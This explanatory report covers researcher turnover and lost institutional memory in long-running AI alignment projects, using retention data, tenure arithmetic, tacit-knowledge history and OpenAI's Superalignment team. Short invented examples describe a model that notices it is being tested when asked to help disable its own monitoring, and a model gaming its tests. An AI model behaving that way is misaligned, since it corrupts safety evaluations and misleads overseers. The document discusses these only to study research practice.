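# Short researcher tenures and institutional memory in long-running AI safety projects

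## How long researchers stay and how long alignment projects take

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, most prominently OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. All three do alignment research, which is work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Some of this work takes a few months and ends in a paper. Much of it belongs to a research line, a series of projects that pursue one question or method over several years, each building on the code, data and judgement from earlier ones. No public dataset seems to record how long alignment projects run, but OpenAI gave one indication in 2023, when it set its Superalignment team a four-year goal. This section uses four years as its yardstick.

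Researchers often leave a line of research before it ends. Tenure here means the time a researcher spends with one employer, not a permanent university post. Two-year retention is the share of a company's hires who still work there two years later, and turnover is the share of a team or organisation that leaves in a year. When people leave, the company may lose institutional memory, which is the knowledge from its past and present members that it can still use. Some of that knowledge is in documents and code, and some is only in the heads of the people who did the work.

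AI companies and the reporters who cover them treat departures as a problem. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* argues that research programmes need trust, institutional knowledge and teams that work together for long periods, and that frequent exits can interrupt projects and unsettle the colleagues who remain. Anthropic told prospective investors in October 2026 that it was "highly dependent" on its co-founders, senior managers and key technical employees, according to Human Resources Director's *Anthropic IPO filing flags talent and AI vendor risks for HR leaders* (2026). Most prospectuses include similar statements, though, and neither source gives a departure rate.

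### Where researchers go

Many researchers who leave go to a rival lab. Nolan (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* that John Jumper, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, left Google DeepMind for Anthropic in June 2026. Of the researchers and advanced engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 60% went to three competitors: 25% to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Researchers who move to a rival lab can usually find comparable models and computing power there, but they have to leave their old code behind.

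Others leave to found an organisation. In August 2026 Jeff Dean, DeepMind's chief scientist and a 27-year veteran of Google, left with three senior colleagues to start a company called Discovery Loop. Some join or set up bodies that examine the labs from outside, such as independent evaluators and government institutes. These two paths can overlap. The Chinese newsletter 不懂经 gives the example of AVERI, an independent auditor founded by former lab employees, in *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (October 2026), a commentary on a New York Magazine feature about people who quit the labs.

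Stays range from a few months to more than a decade. 不懂经 also reports that Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old whose job was to make models more capable and more autonomous, worked at OpenAI from 2023, moved to Anthropic in May 2026 and resigned four months later. David Silver, the reinforcement-learning researcher behind the game-playing system AlphaGo, had spent nearly 13 years at DeepMind before leaving to start Ineffable Intelligence in 2026. Examples of both short and long stays are easy to find, but they don't show how common either is.

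### What the retention figures cover

The most widely cited retention figures come from SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that tracks careers through public profiles. Among people hired at least two years earlier, the share still at the company at the end of their second year was 80% at Anthropic, 78% at DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta.

Everyone in SignalFire's sample had two full years in which to leave. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*, described the 80% more loosely, as a retention rate for employees whom Anthropic had hired over the last two years. Under that description, someone who joined three months ago and has not yet quit would count as retained, and almost any fast-growing company would score well.

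The figures have other limits. The firm relied on LinkedIn profiles, which people write themselves and sometimes forget to update. It counted employees in general, so the figures include recruiters and salespeople as well as researchers. Meta's AI arm had no separate LinkedIn profile, so Meta's 64% covers the whole company and is a poor guide to its AI researchers. The analysis also left out newer labs such as xAI and DeepSeek, which had not operated for the whole period. The hires are also no longer recent. According to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, the Anthropic group joined between 2021 and early 2023, when the company was new and far smaller than it is today. People who join a young company with an unusual mission may well be more attached to it than those who join shortly before a stock-market listing.

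Newer data from Zeki Data, a British data company, measure something different. Zeki used public information to track 20,900 people at ten companies in August 2026, and Nolan published the main results. Its sample is closer to the people this report is about. It includes research scientists, research engineers, machine-learning engineers and members of technical staff, and excludes managers, executives, interns and anyone in a non-technical or customer-facing role. Excluding managers may leave out people who lead a line of research but hold a manager's title.

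Zeki reported that in 2025 Anthropic hired 22 people for every one who left, OpenAI hired 5.7 and Meta hired 3. DeepMind was hiring about 12 people per leaver in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two by the third quarter of 2026. The 2026 figure is not quite comparable with the others because that quarter was still running when Zeki compiled the data and included a burst of well-publicised exits. Zeki also found that research and engineering headcount has grown by about 97% a year at OpenAI, 152% at Anthropic and 27% at DeepMind.

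Neither source gives separate figures for people who work on safety. Nolan's account of the Zeki data divides DeepMind's joiners and leavers by field, such as language models, computer vision or robotics, but alignment is not among the fields. One older count covers safety staff alone, but it comes from a single former employee, Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who joined OpenAI in 2022 and quit in April 2024. He told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that of about 30 people who had worked there on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that could do most economically valuable work), only about 16 were left by August 2024, a loss of nearly half in well under a year.

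The count is rough because Kokotajlo had left the company four months earlier, was openly critical of it, and had to judge who worked on the topic. But Goldman could name ten of the people who had left, including the co-founder John Schulman, and reported no competing number from OpenAI, whose spokesperson replied that the company was proud of its safety record. The count also covers only one company in one bad year, so it does not show the current rate of loss among alignment researchers. Later reports are mostly about individuals. In July 2026, for example, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reported that Johannes Heidecke was leaving as OpenAI's head of safety while the company merged its safety and research groups under a new vice-president.

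### Why average time in post misleads

How long a lab's current researchers have worked there is easy to find out, but it can easily mislead as a measure of how long researchers stay. In a fast-growing company, most people are new whether or not anyone leaves.

If headcount grows by a steady share g every year and no one ever quits, the people who worked at the company t years ago make up 1/(1 + g)^t of today's staff. Integrating that share over all t gives the average tenure of current staff, which is 1/ln(1 + g) years, where ln is the natural logarithm. At OpenAI's growth rate of 97%, the average is 1.47 years, or about 18 months. At Anthropic's 152% it is 13 months, and at DeepMind's 27% it is a little over four years. These differences come entirely from growth, because the calculation assumes that no one leaves, so a shorter average tenure at Anthropic than at DeepMind would not by itself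 show that Anthropic has trouble keeping its people.

Fast hiring alone can produce a short median tenure. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* reported that in November 2026 the investor Paul Kedrosky estimated the median tenure at Anthropic at roughly nine months and argued that so many recent arrivals could put pressure on a company that presents itself as mission-driven. If a company grows steadily and nobody leaves, its median tenure in years is ln 2/ln(1 + g), where g is the annual growth rate. For growth of 152%, that is 0.75 years, or nine months. Kedrosky may still be right about the culture, but his figure is not evidence that people leave, because a company growing at that rate would have the same median tenure if it had never lost an employee.

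If people leave at a constant rate h, the average time current staff have been in post becomes 1/(ln(1 + g) + h). SignalFire's 67% for OpenAI corresponds to an h of about 0.20 a year (minus the logarithm of 0.67, divided by two), which lowers OpenAI's average from 18 months to 14. In the same calculation, the average new hire will stay for 1/h, or five years, even though current staff have been there for only 14 months on average. Anyone planning a project needs to know how long people will stay, but public discussion tends to focus on how long current staff have been there.

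Zeki's ratio of hires to leavers has the same weakness. If two labs both lose staff at a rate of 0.12 a year, but one grows like Anthropic and the other like DeepMind, the first will hire about nine people for each one who leaves and the second about three, even though people are equally willing to stay at both. The gap in the real data, 22 against 2, is wider, so growth probably does not explain all of it.

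The growth rate also gives an estimate of how quickly people leave. For every person who leaves, headcount rises by the ratio of hires to departures minus one, so the annual leaving rate is ln(1 + g) divided by that difference. For OpenAI this gives 0.68/4.7, or 0.14 a year, which would mean a two-year retention of about 75%. For Anthropic it gives 0.92/21, or 0.04 a year, and a two-year retention of about 92%. Both retention estimates are higher than SignalFire's figures. They are crude because they combine a ratio for 2025 with a growth rate averaged over several years. They may also be too high if few people quit in their first months, since a company with many newcomers would then have few departures at first and more later. The method doesn't suit DeepMind, whose ratio has fallen so far that the average growth rate of recent years no longer fits it.

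Growth alone can weaken institutional memory. If staff numbers grow at an annual rate g, at most 1/(1 + g)^4 of today's staff were present four years ago. Even if no one has ever left, that share is at most 38% at DeepMind's growth rate, under 7% at OpenAI's and about 2.5% at Anthropic's. The newcomers may be experienced and know the field very well. Anthropic has said that junior employees fell from 21% to 14% of its technical departments between early 2025 and October 2026, according to *Human Resources Director*. But newcomers did not see which experiments their colleagues tried and abandoned in 2022, so they depend on the small group who did, or on what that group wrote down.

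### The chance of staying for four years

We can use two-year retention to estimate retention over a four-year project if we assume that people leave at a constant rate, so that someone who has stayed for two years is as likely as a new hire to stay for the next two. With OpenAI's two-year retention of 67%, the chance of staying for four years would be 0.67 × 0.67, or 45%. With Anthropic's 80%, it would be 64%.

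Alignment projects usually need several people, and a whole team is much less likely to stay than a single researcher. If five researchers start a project together and each decides independently whether to stay, the chance that all five are there at the end is 0.45 to the fifth power, or under 2%. At 80% retention, it is 11%. The table shows this chance for all four of SignalFire's companies, along with the chance that at least three of the five remain.

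| Company | Two-year retention | One person stays four years | All five stay | At least three of five stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 64% | 11% | 75% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 61% | 8% | 70% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 45% | 2% | 40% |
| Meta (whole company) | 64% | 41% | 1% | 33% |

How bad this is depends on how many of the five researchers the project needs to keep. If each has knowledge that no one else has, the column for all five applies, and a four-year project at any of these companies will probably lose some of that knowledge. If any three can carry on the work, the project has a decent chance at Anthropic and DeepMind but a less than even chance at OpenAI.

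The results are very sensitive to the retention figure. With the leaving rates that follow from Zeki's data, the chance that all five stay rises from 2% to 6% at OpenAI, and from 11% to about 41% at Anthropic. A modest difference in the estimated annual leaving rate has a large effect because it compounds across five people and four years. For Anthropic, the public data are not enough to establish whether the chance of keeping the team intact is closer to 11% or 41%.

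The assumption of a constant leaving rate could be wrong in either direction. People who have stayed for two years may be the contented ones, in which case 45% is too low, or they may stay until some of their shares have vested and then leave, in which case it is too high. The 2021 AlphaFold2 paper allows a rough check. Zeki found that 13 of the 29 people named as authors on it had left DeepMind by August 2026, so 16 remained. At DeepMind's 78% two-year retention, 15 or 16 would remain after five years if the leaving rate were constant. The close match is surely partly luck, since this is a single, famous team.

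AlphaFold also shows that retention figures miss moves between projects within a company. Nolan cites a July 2026 Financial Times report that DeepMind had reassigned most of the paper's authors within the preceding year to other work, including projects related to its Gemini models, enzyme design and nuclear fusion. These people count as retained in the data, even though they left their original project. The percentages in the table are therefore closer to an upper limit on how many people will still be on the project.

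### Departures come in clusters

The calculation's least realistic assumption is that the five decisions are independent, because in practice people often leave in groups. Soon after Jumper left DeepMind for Anthropic, two other AlphaFold researchers, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, followed. The four people who left to start Discovery Loop went together. Fortune (2026) reported that several researchers left the start-up Thinking Machines within days of one another in January 2026. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* reports that one or two important hires can bring in more, and that one major departure can set off others. Tom Hurd, the founder of Zeki Data, told Nolan that researchers who set up their own companies were "bringing some of their friends with them".

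Kokotajlo's count gives some idea of how far the departures were from being independent. SignalFire's figure for OpenAI implies that about 18% of staff leave in a year. If 30 people each had an independent 18% chance of leaving, five or six would leave on average, and the chance of losing 14 or more would be about 3 in 10,000. The comparison is a little unfair, since Kokotajlo's count exists only because people had noticed an exodus, and safety staff may leave at a higher rate in ordinary years too. Even so, chance alone is a poor explanation, and something affected many of them at once.

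Researchers can leave in a cluster without coordinating if they are each responding to the same change of leadership or strategy. Kokotajlo thought these departures were uncoordinated, and described people "sort of individually giving up" as the company turned towards products.

Clustered departures make it more likely that all five people on the project stay, and also more likely that all five leave. In the extreme case, where the five always stay or leave together, the chance that all of them stay equals the chance that a given member does, which is 45%, compared with 2% if departures are independent. The true figure for a lab with OpenAI's retention lies between the two.

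An invented example shows both effects. Suppose there is an even chance that an upheaval hits the lab during the four years. Each researcher has a 20% chance of staying to the end if it does, and a 70% chance if it does not. The average is still 45%, but the chance that all five stay rises from about 2% if departures were independent to about 8%. The chance of losing at least four also rises, from 26% to 38%, and in most of those cases the upheaval drives them out. They are then likely to leave close together, which leaves one person, or no one, to explain the work to whoever takes it over.

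## The knowledge that leaves with a researcher

Someone who takes over an alignment project usually inherits code, data and a few documents, but not everything the last researcher knew. Part of what is missing is tacit knowledge, which the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi define as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly" (quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*). A free week might be enough for a departing researcher to write down what they never got round to recording. If the knowledge can't be written down, a colleague has to learn it by working beside them or rediscover it later.

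Departing researchers also take their memory of failed experiments, the reasons for old decisions, their sense of whom to ask about what, and their habits of working with particular colleagues. Nobody seems to have measured any of these losses among alignment researchers. The best evidence comes from laser physics, nuclear weapons, aircraft production, patents and academic science. The alignment examples in this section are invented.

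### Experimental know-how

In mechanistic interpretability, for example, researchers try to explain a neural network's behaviour by finding the computations inside it. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to split the activity inside a language model into separate features, ideally with one meaning each. Training can go wrong in ways that the main error figure doesn't show. Many features may never switch on, or a single concept may be spread across dozens of them. Someone who has trained fifty sparse autoencoders can tell from a few plots which setting to change. Their successor can run the same code on the first day but may need months to learn when to distrust the output.

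*The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) is the classic account of this kind of knowledge. The TEA laser is a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory first ran one in 1968 but kept it secret until 1970. In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to. He interviewed their members, and later visited the five North American laboratories from which the technique had reached Britain. The laser suited his study because it was small and fairly cheap, and anyone could see whether a copy worked.

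Nobody Collins spoke to had managed to build a working laser from written sources alone, even with preprints and internal reports, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory that had a working laser, or had taken on someone who had worked in one. Of the 12 transfers Collins traced, four involved a person moving for a long period.

The builders often did not know which details mattered. In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins gives the example of a large, heavy capacitor. Anyone working from a circuit diagram would naturally put it on the bench, but the lead to the top electrode would then be too long, and its inductance too high, for the laser to work. Someone who had visited another laboratory would have seen the capacitor in a metal frame close to the electrode and built the same frame, whether or not they understood why.

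Some of what the papers lacked, though, was secret rather than tacit. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article always contained enough to prove that you had done the work, but never enough for anyone else to do it. A later article was unusually detailed, with scale drawings and part numbers. The American group trying to follow it still phoned its authors first, and changed the electrode material because of the call. Collins published before he knew whether that attempt had worked, so his study leaves open whether very good written instructions could have been enough.

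Alignment researchers have a big advantage over laser builders because they can copy code exactly. By the 1980s nuclear weapons designers were in a similar position, because they relied on simulation programs of 100,000 to a million lines. MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed designers at the two American weapons laboratories, Los Alamos and Livermore, for a study published in 1995. As MacKenzie recounts in *Knowing Machines*, the designers insisted that the programs had not replaced judgement. Every program contained approximations, and a designer had to know which of them to trust for which weapon. A prediction within 25% of the measured yield counted as pretty good. One designer tried to put the knowledge that the programs lacked into a classified textbook and found that he could not. A newcomer with the right physics background took five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully.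 One interviewee counted only about fifty good designers in the United States in the late 1980s.

MacKenzie concedes that the designers had an interest in saying this, since some of the testimony came out of a campaign against a complete ban on nuclear testing, and members of a threatened profession may like to think themselves irreplaceable. He and Spinardi therefore also looked at what happened when other people tried to build the bomb. In 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. Soviet scientists, with Stalin's full backing, took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had needed to invent it. Their chief designer, Yuli Khariton, said that his staff still had to do all the same calculations and experiments.

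The comparison is imperfect because the Soviet Union also had to create an entire plutonium industry in those years, which Fuchs could not have supplied. Britain had sent scientists to Los Alamos, so it had some of the people as well as the design, but MacKenzie and Spinardi wrote in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* that its copy also took longer than the original. However, every later nuclear state seems to have succeeded in its first test, in most cases without much personal contact with an earlier programme. Livermore's first three tests failed or disappointed even though its staff could read the Los Alamos data, but in the first two they had deliberately tried a different kind of bomb. The record suggests that capable people can recreate lost know-how, but that it may take them about as long as it took the first time.

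### Failed experiments and forgotten reasons

Suppose an alignment team spends four months building a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to detect when the model is lying. The probe scores very well, but then someone notices that the false statements in the training data are longer than the true ones, so the probe is mostly measuring length. The team drops the idea without writing a paper. Two years later, everyone involved has left, and a new hire proposes the same probe with the same data.

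Collins found a case of this kind among the laser builders. One British laboratory had been given equations for the shape of the electrodes and the impression that they had to be machined very precisely, which it could not manage. Another British laboratory had filed its electrodes roughly to shape from templates, and an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both designs worked. Collins thought the laboratories could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000, as much as the equipment for an expensive TEA laser, by talking to each other.

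The Soviet bomb project shows the value of knowing which approaches to skip. MacKenzie reports that Fuchs's material and the official history of the American project gave the Soviet team the confidence to pursue fewer approaches in parallel than the Americans had, though they still had to learn how to do the work. A list of dead ends might also let an alignment project skip some approaches, and it is much easier to write than a manual of experimental judgement.

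The reasons for a decision are easy to lose because the decision itself stays in the code. Imagine a 500-prompt test of whether a model will help disable its own monitoring. Its author removed 40 of the prompts because, in its written reasoning on them, the model kept mentioning that this was probably a test. A successor finds the 40 prompts in an old folder and puts them back to get a larger sample. With them included, a new model scores better than the old one did, and the lab may conclude that the new model is safer.

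In a 2009 review of nuclear weapons refurbishment, GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, described a costly case in which the reason for a requirement had been forgotten. Engineers were testing the B61 bomb against requirements from the 1960s, including some for conditions in which the military no longer used it. Their attempt to develop a replacement for one of the bomb's plastics added $11 million to the cost. Two years passed before the responsible command told them that the requirement was unnecessary, and changing it took another two. GAO blamed the Defense Department for failing to review its requirements and did not mention departing staff, but people who had known why the requirement existed might have questioned it sooner.

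Staff losses played a larger part in the case of Fogbank, a classified material in the W76 warhead that American plants made in the 1980s. When the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which is responsible for the warheads, began planning in 2000 to make more, it had few records of the process. Almost everyone with production expertise had retired or left, and only a small pilot plant remained of the old facilities. GAO reported that the agency spent $69 million on the resulting production problems, and that the first refurbished warhead was delayed from September 2007 to September 2008.

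GAO attributed the delay only partly to lost knowledge. It also found that the nuclear weapons agency had recognised the risk at the start and made a sensible plan, but then opened the new plant about a year late, did not use the pilot plant as intended, and left the search for a substitute material until late. In a response published by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the agency replied that retirements had complicated the restart, but that the new Fogbank was at least as good as the old. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* argues that the problem was never as serious as advocates of new warheads had claimed, since solving it only required giving it some priority.

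According to Historic Mysteries, a popular history website, the original material depended on an impurity, and a modern cleaning process removed the substance that produced it. Nuclear Watch New Mexico, which links to a Los Alamos article on the recovery, also highlights the impurity. The website implies that the original makers did not know how much the impurity mattered. If so, even perfect handover interviews with all of them would have missed this, but a complete record of each step might have captured it. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) describes such records from the closed Rocky Flats Plant, where staff documented every process used to make thousands of plutonium cores, and says that its scientists still use them. In an alignment project, the equivalent of the cleaning step might be a data filter or a software version that no one thought worth mentioning.

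### Whom to ask and how to work together

Much of what a long-serving researcher knows is about other people. Suppose a team wants to find out why a model has started to game its tests, getting high scores without doing the tasks, and suspects a training run from 18 months ago. A long-serving researcher knows which engineer in another group set up the run and kept the early versions of the model. If that researcher has left, the team may spend weeks looking for the engineer, or never realise that the early versions exist.

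Collins recorded which British laser builders had heard of one another's projects. Among seven laboratories, the link was missing in eight of the 21 possible pairs, so some groups were struggling with problems that another had already solved. The builders learned of the other groups through his interviews, but nobody made new contacts, and he concluded that the main obstacle was rivalry. Colleagues at one company have less reason to hold back, so a directory of who worked on what should be more useful inside an AI lab than those names were to the university groups.

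Researchers' habits of working together are harder to save than their files. In scalable oversight, which develops methods for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot check unaided, two researchers might settle into a routine in which one designs the experiments and the other tries to find flaws in them. After three years, each knows which of the other's doubts to take seriously. If one leaves, an equally able replacement starts without that routine or knowledge.

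Economists have measured this kind of loss by studying what happens after a collaborator dies. In *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation* (2018), Xavier Jaravel, Neviana Petkova and Alex Bell linked American patents to tax records for 1996 to 2012. They compared inventors whose co-inventor had died before the age of 60 with similar inventors who had not lost one. Eight years after the death, the survivors earned about 4% less than they otherwise would have, and their citation-weighted patent output was about 15% lower. The effect came mainly from close-knit teams. The economists ruled out disruption at the firm as the main cause and attributed most of the loss to experience of working together, which makes a partnership more valuable over time.

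*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, working paper 2008, journal version 2010) examined a more eminent group, 112 academic stars who died early and unexpectedly. Their collaborators' quality-adjusted publication rate fell by a lasting 5 to 8% on average. The decline depended more on closeness of ideas than on physical or social closeness. MIT News reported that output dropped most among collaborators whose subjects overlapped most with the star's.

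In the two studies, the inventors mostly lost a practised partnership, while the scientists seem to have lost a source of ideas in a shared field. A small alignment team may depend on both. The survivors in both studies still kept at least 85% of their productivity on average, on these measures. But most of them had other collaborators, and a two-person project that loses one member could do much worse.

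### How far a resignation resembles a death

Economists study deaths because an unexpected death has nothing to do with how the research was going, while a resignation may. Some people leave because a project is failing, and it would have done badly even if they had stayed, so a simple before-and-after comparison would overstate the harm from their leaving. It would understate the harm when people leave after a great success, because the hardest part is already done. The estimates from deaths are therefore probably more reliable, even though deaths are rarer than resignations.

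A resignation should be easier on colleagues than a death, because there is usually some notice and the researcher can still answer questions afterwards. Two academics can keep writing papers together after one of them changes university. At frontier labs, however, the person who left may have signed a confidentiality agreement, and may now work for a competitor that does not want its staff helping their old employer. They also lose access to the models and code, so their advice goes out of date.

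Collins's physicists had no military or contractual duty of secrecy, but they still withheld information from rivals. They rarely refused a visit, but some showed only part of the apparatus, and others answered every question but volunteered nothing, which works well when visitors don't know what to ask. One told Collins that he gave "the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". A former colleague who is now at another AI lab may feel obliged to withhold information in the same way.

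Published papers fill some of the gap, but less than they used to. Nolan cites a Financial Times report from April 2025 that DeepMind had tightened its internal review and introduced a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. The report was not specifically about alignment research, but a safety result that depends on commercially valuable training methods could plausibly face the same restrictions. If so, fewer people outside the lab could help it recover lost knowledge.

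How a researcher's departure compares with a death depends on whether the loss is measured for the field or for the lab. The field keeps the knowledge of a researcher who changes employers, because they go on using it, even if only in private at another company. Outsiders may also take up the subject. Organizations and Markets' *Azoulay on Star Scientists* (2015) describes a follow-up study in which collaborators published less in a dead star's field, but other scientists published 8% more. For the old employer, a move to a secretive rival may be nearly as bad as a death, and worse than one if the researcher's closest colleagues follow. The estimates from deaths therefore look like an upper limit on the field's loss from an ordinary departure, but not on the lab's.

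### The AlphaFold2 authors

By August 2026, 13 of the AlphaFold2 paper's 29 authors had left DeepMind, one of the few available counts of departures from a famous AI team. Jumper and the two AlphaFold colleagues who followed him to Anthropic can presumably keep working as they did before, while DeepMind has lost what each of them knew and their practice in working together.

The count does not show how much knowledge DeepMind lost, because the 29 researchers counted did not all know equally much about the system. Losing Jumper, who led the work, may have removed more knowledge than losing several others together. AlphaFold2 is also not alignment research. DeepMind published a very detailed description of the system along with the code for running it, and in 2022 an outside project called OpenFold trained its own version from scratch to similar accuracy. The written record was therefore enough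 for skilled outsiders to reproduce at least the system itself, unlike the written record in Collins's laser study.

DeepMind may also no longer have needed what the leavers knew, since it had moved most of the authors to other work. Those who stayed can still answer questions about old decisions, even if they now work on Gemini. Measuring the damage would require knowing whether later work on proteins slowed down or new staff repeated old mistakes, which the count of authors doesn't show.

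### How turnover drains a stock of knowledge

The cost of a departure depends on how long the knowledge would have stayed useful anyway. A simple model makes the point. Let K be a team's stock of useful knowledge at the start of a year. Then

K(next year) = (1 − d)(1 − q(1 − s))K + I

where d is the share of knowledge that becomes obsolete during the year, q is the share of people who leave, s is the share of their knowledge that they hand over first, and I is what the team newly learns. If a fifth of the team leaves (q = 0.2) and hands over half of what it knows (s = 0.5), departures remove a tenth of the stock. The rest then ages at the rate d.

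If these numbers stay the same every year, the stock settles where losses equal new learning:

K = I / (1 − (1 − d)(1 − q(1 − s)))

If knowledge ages slowly, with d = 0.1, a team that nobody left would build up a stock of I/0.1, or ten years' worth of learning. With the departures just described, the stock settles at I/(1 − 0.9 × 0.9), or about 5.3 years' worth, which is 47% lower. If knowledge ages quickly, with d = 0.5, a team without departures builds up only two years' worth. The same departures reduce that to about 1.8 years' worth, a fall of 9%, because most of what the departing researchers knew would soon have been useless.

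The table shows how far the long-run stock falls when a fifth of the team leaves each year.

| Knowledge that becomes obsolete each year | Leavers hand over nothing | They hand over half | They hand over 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64% | 47% | 26% |
| 20% | 44% | 29% | 14% |
| 30% | 32% | 19% | 9% |
| 50% | 17% | 9% | 4% |

Research on aircraft manufacturing offers a check on whether losses of this size are realistic. In *Learning and Forgetting* (2000), the economist C. Lanier Benkard estimated how quickly experience was lost in building the Lockheed L-1011 TriStar, an airliner produced between 1970 and the mid-1980s. Workers normally need fewer hours for each plane as they gain experience. At Lockheed the hours fell at first, then rose after the company cut production. Benkard could explain this pattern only if experience was lost over time, and he estimated that about 39% of the accumulated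 experience disappeared each year. He also found that experience with one version of the plane carried over only partly to the next.

Benkard measured hours per plane and did not follow individual workers, so his 39% includes departures and every other way experience is lost. In the model, a total loss of 39% with q = 0.2 and s = 0.5 would mean an obsolescence rate of about 32%, and departures would lower the long-run stock by about 17%. Aircraft assembly differs from AI research, and there is no comparable estimate for an alignment team.

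Knowledge probably goes out of date much faster in some parts of alignment research than in others. Knowing which prompts get past one model's safeguards, or which settings make training stable on one version of the lab's software, may be of little use after the next model or two. A lab can lose the people who know such things without much harm, as long as it has enough staff to learn the new version. Knowing how a test can mislead its designers, or why a plausible method of oversight failed, may stay useful for a decade. Long-running projects depend heavily on this longer-lasting knowledge, so high turnover should hurt them more than it hurts routine testing of each new model.

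A lab might take some time to notice that turnover causes a larger loss when knowledge goes out of date slowly. Suppose two teams start with a full stock of knowledge, then lose a fifth of their members each year, and those who leave hand over half of what they know. After one year, the team whose knowledge ages slowly is 9% below its starting point, and the team whose knowledge ages quickly is 5% below. After four years, they are 27% and 9% below. By then the second team has had nearly all of its eventual loss, while the first has had little more than half.

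The same logic applies to recovery from a sudden exodus. If 14 of 30 people leave at once, as in Daniel Kokotajlo's count of OpenAI's safety staff, and hand over half of what they know, the team loses 23% of its stock of knowledge. If nobody else leaves and new learning continues at the old rate, the gap halves in a year with d = 0.5. With d = 0.1, halving the gap takes between six and seven years, longer than a four-year project lasts.

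The model ignores turnover's effect on new learning, which may slow down when newcomers have to work out what their predecessors knew, or speed up if they arrive with better ideas. It also treats each person's knowledge as entirely separate, which overstates the harm from turnover in a team whose members share their work. If two people both know everything important, leave independently of each other, and whoever stays always trains a new partner, then 20% turnover destroys only 4% of the stock each year, even with no handover. With slow-ageing knowledge, the long-run stock then falls by 26% instead of 64%. If the two always resign together, it still falls by 64%.

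## A four-year programme that lost its leaders: OpenAI's Superalignment team

OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted about ten months of a planned four years. This case of an alignment programme losing its leaders is unusually well documented, because the team published its main experiment with code and reporters followed what happened to its members. The evidence on why the programme ended is weaker, since much of it comes from people who spoke anonymously.

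### The plan and the promised computing power

OpenAI announced the team in July 2023 in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), with the aim of solving the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence (AI much smarter than people) within four years. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team. They started with OpenAI's existing alignment researchers and added people from other teams.

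AI companies rely heavily on human ratings to align their models. People compare a model's answers, and further training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. This stops working when a model writes, say, a million lines of code that nobody can check. Sutskever and Leike wanted to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, and then run it with vast amounts of computing power, or compute, rather than rely on people to solve the whole problem by hand.

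The team would first have to align that system. For training, it planned to use AI to help people judge other AI systems (scalable oversight) and to study how models apply what people teach them to tasks that people can't supervise (generalisation). To check the result, it would automate the search for bad behaviour and for suspicious computations inside the model. Finally, it would deliberately train misaligned models and see whether its methods caught the worst of them. That final test would cover all the earlier work, so the plan needed people who would still understand that work in the third and fourth years.

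OpenAI promised the team 20% of the compute it had secured by July 2023, to be used over four years. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cites six people familiar with the team's work who said it never received anything close to this. The team got a much smaller share through the company's ordinary quarterly budget, and senior managers routinely refused its requests for extra graphics processors between budget rounds. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

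Whether OpenAI had broken its promise by May 2024 depends on what the promise meant. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody told the team whether to expect 20% every year, 5% every year, or 1 or 2% at first and most of the compute in the fourth year. If OpenAI meant 5% a year, the team was due only about 4% after ten months, and Kahn gives no figure for what it got. The announcement also said that many teams would contribute to the goal, so OpenAI could have counted some of their compute. The refused requests are better evidence of a shortage, because they don't depend on what the 20% meant.

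### The weak-to-strong experiment

The team published its best-known result in December 2023, in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023). They studied how people might supervise a model that is better than they are at the task. No such model existed to test, so they used a small model in place of the human supervisor and a much larger one in place of the superhuman system.

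For each task, they took three steps:

1. They trained a small model on correct answers and had it label a new set of examples. It made many mistakes. Its accuracy is the weak score.
2. They trained a large model on those flawed labels and tested it against the correct answers. Its accuracy is the weak-to-strong score.
3. They trained another copy of the large model on correct answers, to estimate the best it could do. Its accuracy is the strong ceiling.

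They then calculated the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (weak-to-strong score − weak score) / (strong ceiling − weak score)

Suppose the small model scores 60%, the large model trained on its labels scores 75%, and the ceiling is 90%. The PGR is 15/30, or 0.5, so weak supervision recovered half of the gap. A PGR of 0 means the large model did no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means it reached the ceiling despite the bad labels. The measure is unreliable when the small model's score is close to the ceiling. If they are 60% and 62%, a change of one percentage point in the large model's score moves the PGR by 0.5.

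The PGR might not have been above 0, because the large model learns from labels that contain the small model's mistakes and could have copied them. But the large model may already be able to do the task from its earlier training, in which case the labels only have to show it which task to do. The large model did better than its supervisor in almost every setting, though the size of the improvement varied a great deal between tasks.

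| Task | PGR with simple training | Change to the training | PGR after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | About 25% for the widest gap between models, often above 50% for the largest students | Reward the large model for confidence in its own answers | Nearly 80% for the widest gap |
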